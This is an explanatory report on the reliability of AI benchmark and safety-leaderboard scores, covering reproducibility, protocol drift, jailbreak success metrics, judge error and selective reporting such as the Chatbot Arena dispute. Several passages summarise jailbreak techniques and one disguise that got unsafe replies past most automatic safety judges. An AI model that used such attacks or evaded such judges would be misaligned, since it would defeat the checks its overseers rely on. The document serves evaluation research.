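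An undocumented score may also be correct. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a trial in which the Every Eval Ever team reran tasks from HELM leaderboards. Most of the new scores matched the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. IBM is a partner in the project and gives no figures for how closely the scores matched. HELM is also unusually open about its methods, so scores from other leaderboards might be harder to reproduce.

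Unreported settings do the most harm when a rerun gives a different score. If an outsider measures an attack success rate of 12% and the developer has published 3%, the developer can say the outsider used the wrong settings. Nobody can tell whether that explains the difference without the original settings.

### How often do testers disagree?

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the audit, only one party had published a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. About 900 pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores on a metric differed by more than 5% of its range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. They report two different rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%.

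The two figures have different denominators. The 7.2% is about 65 of the roughly 900 pairs. The 51.9% is 94 of 181 groups, each with scores from at least two organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. A benchmark can have several metrics or subsets, so 65 pairs can produce 94 disagreements.

Most of the 900 pairs had no scores that the site could compare, since the 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs. The remaining pairs, more than 700, apparently count as agreeing in the 7.2% figure only because the site never compared them. A pair can go uncompared when testers use different metrics. For example, HELM reports "COT correct" on MMLU-Pro (the share of answers that are correct after step-by-step reasoning), which the site keeps separate from plain accuracy.

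The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often two organisations disagree when their scores are comparable, but it is still rough. The 181 groups are not a random sample, and some of the disagreements may come from errors in matching names. The researchers checked samples of 200 names of each kind and found that their software had matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They acknowledge that treating two benchmarks as one would create false disagreements.

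In the audit's most striking example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The two scores may belong to different models, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. GPT-5 is a clearer case. Three organisations' scores for it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Differences in set-up can produce gaps of this size even when every tester is honest.

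The five-point threshold also suits some tests better than others. AIME has 30 problems, so two runs of the same model would count as disagreeing if one solved two more problems than the other. On a safety test, the threshold can be far too loose. Attack success rates of 1% and 5% on 1,000 prompts would count as agreeing, even though they differ by a factor of five and by about five standard errors.

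### Who publishes safety results?

Readers of public safety benchmarks seldom have to rely on the developer's word alone. In the audit, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of model-benchmark pairs on safety tests, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 15.1% on agentic ones. This fits with the best-known safety leaderboards, whose hosts mostly test the models themselves. A host that runs one benchmark on 50 models adds 50 third-party results.

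Reuel and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort the benchmarks by name alone, then inspected the results and corrected some of them. The safety category is slightly broader than its name suggests, since it includes CyBench, which measures how well a model can carry out hacking tasks. The audit probably includes few of the in-house tests that developers describe in system cards, because those tests rarely have the name of a shared benchmark.

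A third-party score can be wrong too, and most models have only one score on most safety benchmarks. The low figure of 0.8% means that the one tester is usually an outsider, not that a second tester has confirmed the result.

Agentic tests have the highest share of results that come only from the developer, and none of their entries in the audit included the plan or the limits of the run. These settings can change a safety score considerably, since an agent allowed 100 steps to complete a harmful task may well succeed where one allowed 10 steps fails.

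*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), another study by members of EvalEval, found a large difference in detail between developers' reports and outside ones. It examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from developers who tested their own models alongside competitors' models. The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

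The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention of one, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64.

That comparison is probably unfair to developers. The researchers collected developers' reports whether or not they discussed a subject and gave them a zero if they didn't, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject. A paper only on bias would average less than 0.5 if it got a zero for each of the other six subjects, so the third-party average of 2.64 must leave out most such zeros. The study is better evidence that developers often omit these subjects than that they describe their tests less carefully when they do run them.

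Sensitive content is closest to what safety leaderboards measure, and developers reported it more fully than most other subjects. Even so, OpenAI's release reports averaged 1.29 and Anthropic's 1.33, between a vague mention and a bare result. Google's averaged 2.0. An interviewee from a company told the researchers that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic test intensively for sensitive content, so a thin report doesn't necessarily mean little testing.

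Some reports have become less detailed over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. One interviewee said that companies run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The study included only ten interviews, and it scored how much each report disclosed without judging the quality of the tests, so a clear account of a badly designed test could earn a 3.

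### Records that make a test repeatable

*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 22 September 2026) presents joint work by EvalEval and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's existing harness, Inspect, runs the tests, and EvalEval's existing database publishes results in a common format.

AISI says it built its testing framework, Inspect, to make evaluations reproducible and comparable across providers. An Inspect log normally records the task, the model's name, the settings, each prompt and reply, and the score. A converter turns these logs into Every Eval Ever records, which can hold individual replies as well as the overall result. Contributors cannot delete a record or quietly overwrite it. If two testers get different scores, both stay in the database. IBM Research gives the example of conflicting results for a Llama model.

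An outsider with a full log can repeat a run using the same prompts and settings, or have a different judge score the saved replies without querying the model again. Rescoring is especially useful for closed models, because a developer can withdraw a model and make a new run impossible. If the new judge finds 60 harmful replies where the original judge found 20, readers can look at the replies on which the two judges disagree.

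Repeating a run in this way does not test whether its conclusion holds on new prompts. As at MERA, the submitter could also have edited the log. Every Eval Ever accepts records with blank fields, so not every result in the database is guaranteed to be rerunnable.

Safety testers have good reasons not to publish everything. A full log of successful attacks could include working instructions for causing harm, and developers could train later models on the published prompts. The AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that work on AI measurement, recommends a flexible standard in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. A tester could meet much of that standard by publishing the settings, the judge and the number of attempts, which would not help an attacker much, and sharing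 the prompts and replies only with trusted reviewers.

Cost is less of an obstacle to reproducing simple tests than agentic ones. The Every Eval Ever team estimates that reproducing all the results in its database would cost up to $370,000. IBM Research puts the number of results at about 230,000, so the average cost is at most about $1.60 per result. But the estimate leaves out agentic tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, all of which need far more computation.

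## When do two scores on the same benchmark measure different things?

Two scores side by side on a leaderboard often come from separate tests whose settings nobody tried to match. A test's protocol is everything that determines how testers run it: the items, the prompts around them, the tools the model can use, how much it reasons before answering, the number of attempts, the budget, how attempts are combined into a score (aggregation), and the judge. Protocol drift is a change in any of these, over time or between testers, while the benchmark keeps its name. Some changes barely affect a score, but others can move an attack success rate from 3% to 96%.

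### How developers ran SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source software. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Developers reported scores on it with many major releases until OpenAI concluded that it no longer measured progress well. Different developers used different protocols, and Anthropic's often changed from one release to the next.

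| Models | What the developer ran |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same set-up as Claude 4, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |
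| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 runs where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, with tools for running commands, handling files and submitting, averaged over 10 runs |

The missing tasks can shift a score by a few points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, attributes OpenAI's use of 477 tasks instead of 500 to trouble with the software environments, so there is no sign that OpenAI dropped tasks its models failed. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but on all 500 it would score 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them. That 4.6-point range is wide enough to change the ranking of models with close scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other when they all used one harness, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents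 Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

The number of runs matters least, because averaging more of them makes a score steadier without systematically raising or lowering it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier study in which repeated runs of one unchanged set-up had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.75 points for an average of four runs and 0.3 points for an average of 25.

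Turning on reasoning or tools changes the expected score, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove the effect. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with it on, so some of the difference between their scores may come from that setting.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that four developers published with new models in one week of September 2026. On AutomationBench, a test of agents, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta listed them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Agreement between tables can also mislead. Google and Anthropic both listed Opus 5 at 75.4% on another test because Google had copied Anthropic's number.

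### Prompts, length limits and the 2024 joint test

Epoch AI compared four widely used programs that run GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Each words its instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce with only 198 questions. Prompt wording is therefore a minor concern for current reasoning models on simple tests.

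*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, between October and November 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted its answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

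The institutes disagreed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. On F1, which balances missed and wrong answers, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. This time the gap came from different prompting, not a mistake. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions.

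One gap came from a fault and the other from a legitimate choice, but a reader could not have told which was which from the published numbers alone. The teams could find out because they met weekly and read each other's transcripts, which rival developers do not do.

### Tools and the harness

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters for agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites tests on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. On the full benchmark, Epoch AI reports smaller but still large differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

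Most such comparisons ran each combination of model and harness once, so they can't separate the harness's effect from chance. Liu and Han tested seven models in three popular harnesses and added the missing control by repeating runs with the same model and harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run in the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points.

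*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives similar results for three models in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, and the model explained 2.7%. Measured as standard deviations (the square roots of these figures), the harness's typical effect was about a third of the model's.

Some individual gaps between harnesses are more worrying than the average gap. In Liu and Han's tests, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led one of them by 14 points. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark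 and 73.4% with a full one. The very large gaps in the literature may therefore result more from poor connections between harness, model and test than from one harness being better designed.

All of this evidence is about capability. On a safety test, a poor connection or other software fault would tend to make an agent look safer. The services that run the models also have faults. Epoch AI found that some providers returned empty or shortened replies, and that one route to a model did not apply the requested reasoning level.

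### How large a budget did the agent have?

An agent's budget limits how many tokens, steps or hours it can use before the tester stops it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent tries to break into. OpenAI takes the figure from an evaluation by the UK's AISI and adds that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The playbook does not say whether the 59% gain is relative or in percentage points.

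AISI's accounts of related tests support the finding. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so a tenfold increase adds about 3.3 times as much as a doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A run with the larger budget costs only about $10 on average.

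Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so giving every model the same budget does not make their scores fully comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models have an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes a human about 2 hours if they can use 2.5 million tokens, and one that takes 14 hours if they can use 50 million. A small budget therefore understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. The effect depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

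Cyber tests like these help to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a low score benefits its developer. The developer can easily get a lower score by running the test on a tight budget.

### How attempts change an attack success rate

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode has an attack success rate of 1.45% per conversation on Gray Swan's leaderboard. If each try succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9855⁵⁰, or about 52%, in 50 tries and about 77% in 100. A tester could correctly report either 1.45% or 52% for the same model, depending on whether the score covers one try or 50.

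The 52% is only an illustration, since real tries are not independent. Some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 14.5% of the time and the other nine never do. The average is still 1.45%, but after 50 tries only about 10% of the requests would have succeeded. Such variation always makes the true figure lower than the formula's. Attackers who learn from their failures raise it, and in Gray Swan's competition they eventually got every forbidden behaviour out of this model.

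Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks that counted success differently for each. The first attack had a success rate of 89%, counting a request as successful if any of 392 replies passed. The second had a rate of 31%, based on a single reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed 98% of the time under the first rule. They also sent 160 requests, without any attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

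The number of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna with 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack had up to 25 replies per request, though, and the story had one. When each could have at most five, the story won by 50 points. (The researchers also cut the number of separate searches in the rewording attack, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

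Attacks have their own settings, and researchers often report only the result from the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends publishing the gap between the best result and the average across settings, along with the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply under at least one setting. A defender needs the second figure because an attacker can try every setting.

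Gray Swan's board avoids the worst of this problem by dividing each model's successful attacks by its number of conversations, which ranges from 14,724 for OpenAI's o3 to 120,639 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. On raw counts, o3 would look safest by far, with 361 successful attacks against at least 1,636 for every other model. But its success rate of 2.45% puts it sixth, level with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 2,281 successes in 93,069 conversations.

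Chance is a small problem for o3's score because the sample is large, with a standard error of about 0.13 points. Timing is a bigger problem. The board records when someone first got each model to commit all of a wave's forbidden behaviours. For the first wave, that happened between 8 and 12 March 2025 for the other named models, and on 5 April for o3. People who attacked o3 in April could use what they had learned on other models in March, which would raise its rate. Alternatively, the most skilled competitors may have moved on, which would lower it. The two models' identical rates were therefore measured under different conditions.

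### How the judge changes the score

The earliest automatic judges searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted the attack as successful if they found none. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate 1,361 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Compared with their ratings, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average. Many replies that did not refuse were useless to an attacker.

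Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three questions about each reply: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does vague nonsense. This judge's average error was only 0.012.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. They translated requests into languages that models know less well, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of the eight attacks they tested, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a model scored the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back, so they contained neither a refusal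 nor any help.

Better judges still disagree, though much less. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies. On a set of 400, a judge called JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT was second with 89.5%. The developers of JADES also built that set, which may have helped their judge, but JADES came first on another team's data too.

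Replies to disguised requests are harder to judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic judges on four models' replies to Chinese questions that covered harmful subjects and had been rewritten to get past safeguards. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones.

About 20% of these replies were unsafe. With each judge's error rates, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for an expected score shows what a leaderboard would print:

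| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Expected score if 20% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the true rate partly by luck, because its false alarms roughly replace the unsafe replies it misses.

A host that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If A is the published score, the true rate is (A − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), where TPR is the share of unsafe replies the judge flags and FPR is the share of safe replies it flags. For WildGuard that gives (7.1 − 3.1)/(23.1 − 3.1), or 20%. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the replies being scored, and they vary a great deal between attacks. The most successful disguise hid a short answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text. It drew unsafe replies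 91% of the time, but no judge flagged more than 26% of them, so a leaderboard that relied on one of these judges could rank it among the weakest attacks.

The reference labels in this study are open to dispute. AI models assigned most of them, experts checked samples, and the underlying policy is private. In one example, a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking counts as unsafe. A judge that disagrees with that label may be using a different definition of harm, and two leaderboards with different judges may also be using different definitions.

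### When should a protocol change?

Changing a benchmark's protocol lets testers correct errors. When the Singapore institute corrected its GSM8K score by more than six points, the new score was much more accurate but less comparable with the old one. Testers can also update the protocol as they learn how to get better performance from models. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks in a harness that condenses earlier work. A test without that feature would understate what an attacker could do with the model.

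OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends a different protocol for each kind of claim. To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a fixed set of them. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic set-up. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. A single score can't support all three kinds of claim, so testers who build a custom set-up should also report results from a standard one.

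Liu and Han's results show that a harness can help one model and hurt another, so choosing one as the standard can favor some models over others. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as an example of a standard harness for comparing coding agents. A host would do better to choose two or three harnesses from different developers.

When a protocol changes, rerunning an old model under the new protocol separates the effect of the change from progress in the model. Suppose a developer reports that attack success fell from 10% on its old model to 4% on its new one, but changed the protocol in between. If the old model scores 6% under the new protocol, four of the six points came from the protocol and two from the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, did this when it added tasks and moved to a new harness. According to OpenAI, METR announced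 the change as version 1.1 and tested models again. Outsiders cannot rerun the old model once the developer has withdrawn it, but if only the judge has changed, they may be able to rescore saved replies.

Hosts can prevent some drift by setting rules for entries. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, requires five trials per task and forbids changes to the time, memory and storage limits. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that hosts require every entry to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a fingerprint of the software environment. Entries on a safety leaderboard would also need to state the judge's version and the number of attempts.

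## What happens when submitters choose which results to publish?

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they turned out. It can bias a leaderboard's ranking even if every published score is accurate. If one developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score, while a rival tests one version and publishes whatever it gets, the first developer will tend to rank higher even if its models are no better.

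### Why the best of several scores is too good

Suppose a developer has N versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of μ, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation s. Let F(x) be the probability that one measured score is at most x. The best of the N scores is at most x only if all of them are, so

P(best ≤ x) = F(x)ᴺ.

The median of the best score is the value of x at which F(x)ᴺ = 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this median is μ + 1.5s for ten versions, where F(x) is 0.933, and about μ + 1.95s for 27. The mean of the best score is slightly higher, at μ + 1.54s for ten versions and about μ + 2s for 27.

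On a safety test, the developer would pick the lowest rate of unsafe replies. Suppose its models all have a true rate of 2% and each is tested on 1,000 prompts, which gives the standard error of 0.44 percentage points calculated earlier. The best of ten models would score about 1.3% on average, and the best of 27 about 1.1%. A rival with a safer model, whose true rate is 1.7%, would usually rank below either of these if it ran only one test.

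### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, not safety. It opened in 2023 and has since been called LMArena and Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena ignores votes cast after it reveals the models' names.

The host converts these votes, which it calls battles, into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected chance of winning a vote is

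1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it. The host picks the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that never faced each other if they faced some of the same opponents. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the standard error of a rating based on n votes is about 347/√n points when the opponents are evenly matched. That is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and 11 points for 1,000.

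### The version of Llama 4 that Meta did not release

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then found that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

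The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped to fifth place when the Arena adjusted for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd once the Arena tested it, though the gaps between neighbouring models were often small.

Meta's announcement was accurate, since it called the version experimental. The Arena's operators complained in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little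 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was very critical of Meta in that interview, but this part of his account fits what the Arena had already shown.

### Private variants, data and removals

Meta had also been testing many other versions. Singh and colleagues gathered 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, in which they asked each model who it was and who had trained it. From the answers, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Models can be wrong about their own identity (some of the Arena's own experimental software claimed to be ChatGPT), but the researchers could also have missed variants that weren't in their sample. Several of the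 researchers work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the Arena.

Developers could keep a variant's score private by withdrawing the variant. The researchers therefore couldn't see how Meta's 27 variants had scored, so the size of any gain from choosing among them is unknown.

To measure the effect directly, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. This supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that can withdraw the lower score benefits from such variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so voters probably did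 prefer one version. Two pairs are too few to establish the typical gain.

Developers also received very different amounts of data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to about 34% of a day's sampled battles, compared with up to 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. These maximum rates come from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, so they have a best-of-N bias in favour of companies with many models, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap.

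Data from Arena conversations could help a developer tune its models to the Arena. The researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from these conversations. The share of comparisons they won against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training data. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

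The fourth complaint was about models the Arena had stopped testing. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost disappeared from battles by spring 2025, but the official list of retired models contained only 47. This affected about 88% of open models and 80% of closed ones. Removing models can distort the ratings because the questions people ask change over time. For example, a model that is good at coding would miss out on later votes if it was removed before coding questions became common. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of all four.

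### The Arena's reply

The Arena's operators first answered the complaint by saying they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one that scores highest.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* was more detailed. Its strongest objection was to the researchers' simulation, which had suggested that private testing could add 100 points to a rating. The Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation drew random scores with an arbitrary spread and did not use the Arena's rating method. In the Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gave a gain of about 11 points. That figure is reasonable, since the derivation above gives 2.25 × 6.3, or about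 14 points.

Singh and colleagues revised their simulation to include battles and ratings. The simulation now shows a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the revised paper still lists 100 points for ten. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to count as bias. The researchers assume that variants differ in quality, so picking the best score partly picks a better model. The Arena considers that part legitimate because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

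If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 6.3, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The best of 50 then scores about 47 points above the average variant. On average, about 4 points of that lead are luck (a fraction 6.3²/21²), and the other 43 reflect a real difference in what voters prefer. The Arena is therefore right that the error in the winner's score is small. But the 43 points are useful to customers only if the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do, and if voters prefer what customers need. Developers who run fewer tests are also less likely to find a variant that voters like.

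The Arena's other objections had mixed success:

- **Identical copies.** The Arena complained that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The revised paper includes them.
- **Open models' share of the data.** The Arena said that open models had 40.9%, not 8.8%. The smaller figure matches the share of fully open-source models alone. The revised paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to the Arena's.
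- **Training on Arena data.** The Arena pointed out that the researchers had measured the gain on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not with real voters. This is correct, so the result shows that such training can help but not by how much it would raise an Arena rating.
- **An unstated policy.** The Arena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. The LMSYS (2024) policy does describe private testing and withdrawal, but it does not mention testing several variants at once.
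- **Favouritism.** The Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiments, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. An equal right is of little use to developers who don't know they have it.

The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted at the NeurIPS conference keeps most of the main figures, but its abstract no longer names Meta as the developer with 27 variants.

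### What the rules say now

The Arena changed several rules after the dispute. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that every developer could test multiple variants, and promised a public list of retired models. The rules as of October 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep both provisions. A developer that wants a public score shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and the Arena removes the model if they differ. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it.

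Developers can still withdraw unreleased models, and the rules do not require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested or how they scored. If a model collected votes before release, the Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Fresh votes help correct for luck because they were not used to choose which variant to release. But if the old votes still count, a score based on 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones would retain 60% of the original error.

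The commitments have become weaker in one respect. The mid-2025 policy promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while the current one promises only a fraction of the data.

### The same choices in safety reports

A developer writing its own safety report has more freedom than one submitting to the Arena, because no host counts its attempts. It decides which benchmarks to include, which version of the model to test, which other models to compare it with, and when to stop testing.

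*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three of the most detailed model reports available at the time, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report includes tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so a low score on these tests is reassuring.

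OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virology laboratories, using questions with one correct answer each. It scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, which suggested that this dangerous ability had not grown. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Both pairs of scores are accurate, but the newer model's improvement showed only in the harder format. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the format to get a better result.

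Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows how much it improved but not how dangerous it might be. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, whom Gemini beat on three of the six tests and plausibly matched on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder format than Gemini did.

Readers can't tell from a missing benchmark score alone why a developer left it out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older capability tests. Leading models already score close to the maximum on both, which is a good reason to drop them, but a developer might also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result was unflattering.

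A developer's choice of when to stop testing is even harder to detect. A model that gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts has a 13% chance of giving none on 100 independent prompts. If the developer keeps testing the model on new sets of 100 until it passes, the chance of a clean result within ten tries is 76%, and the published result would be true of the 100 prompts it covers.

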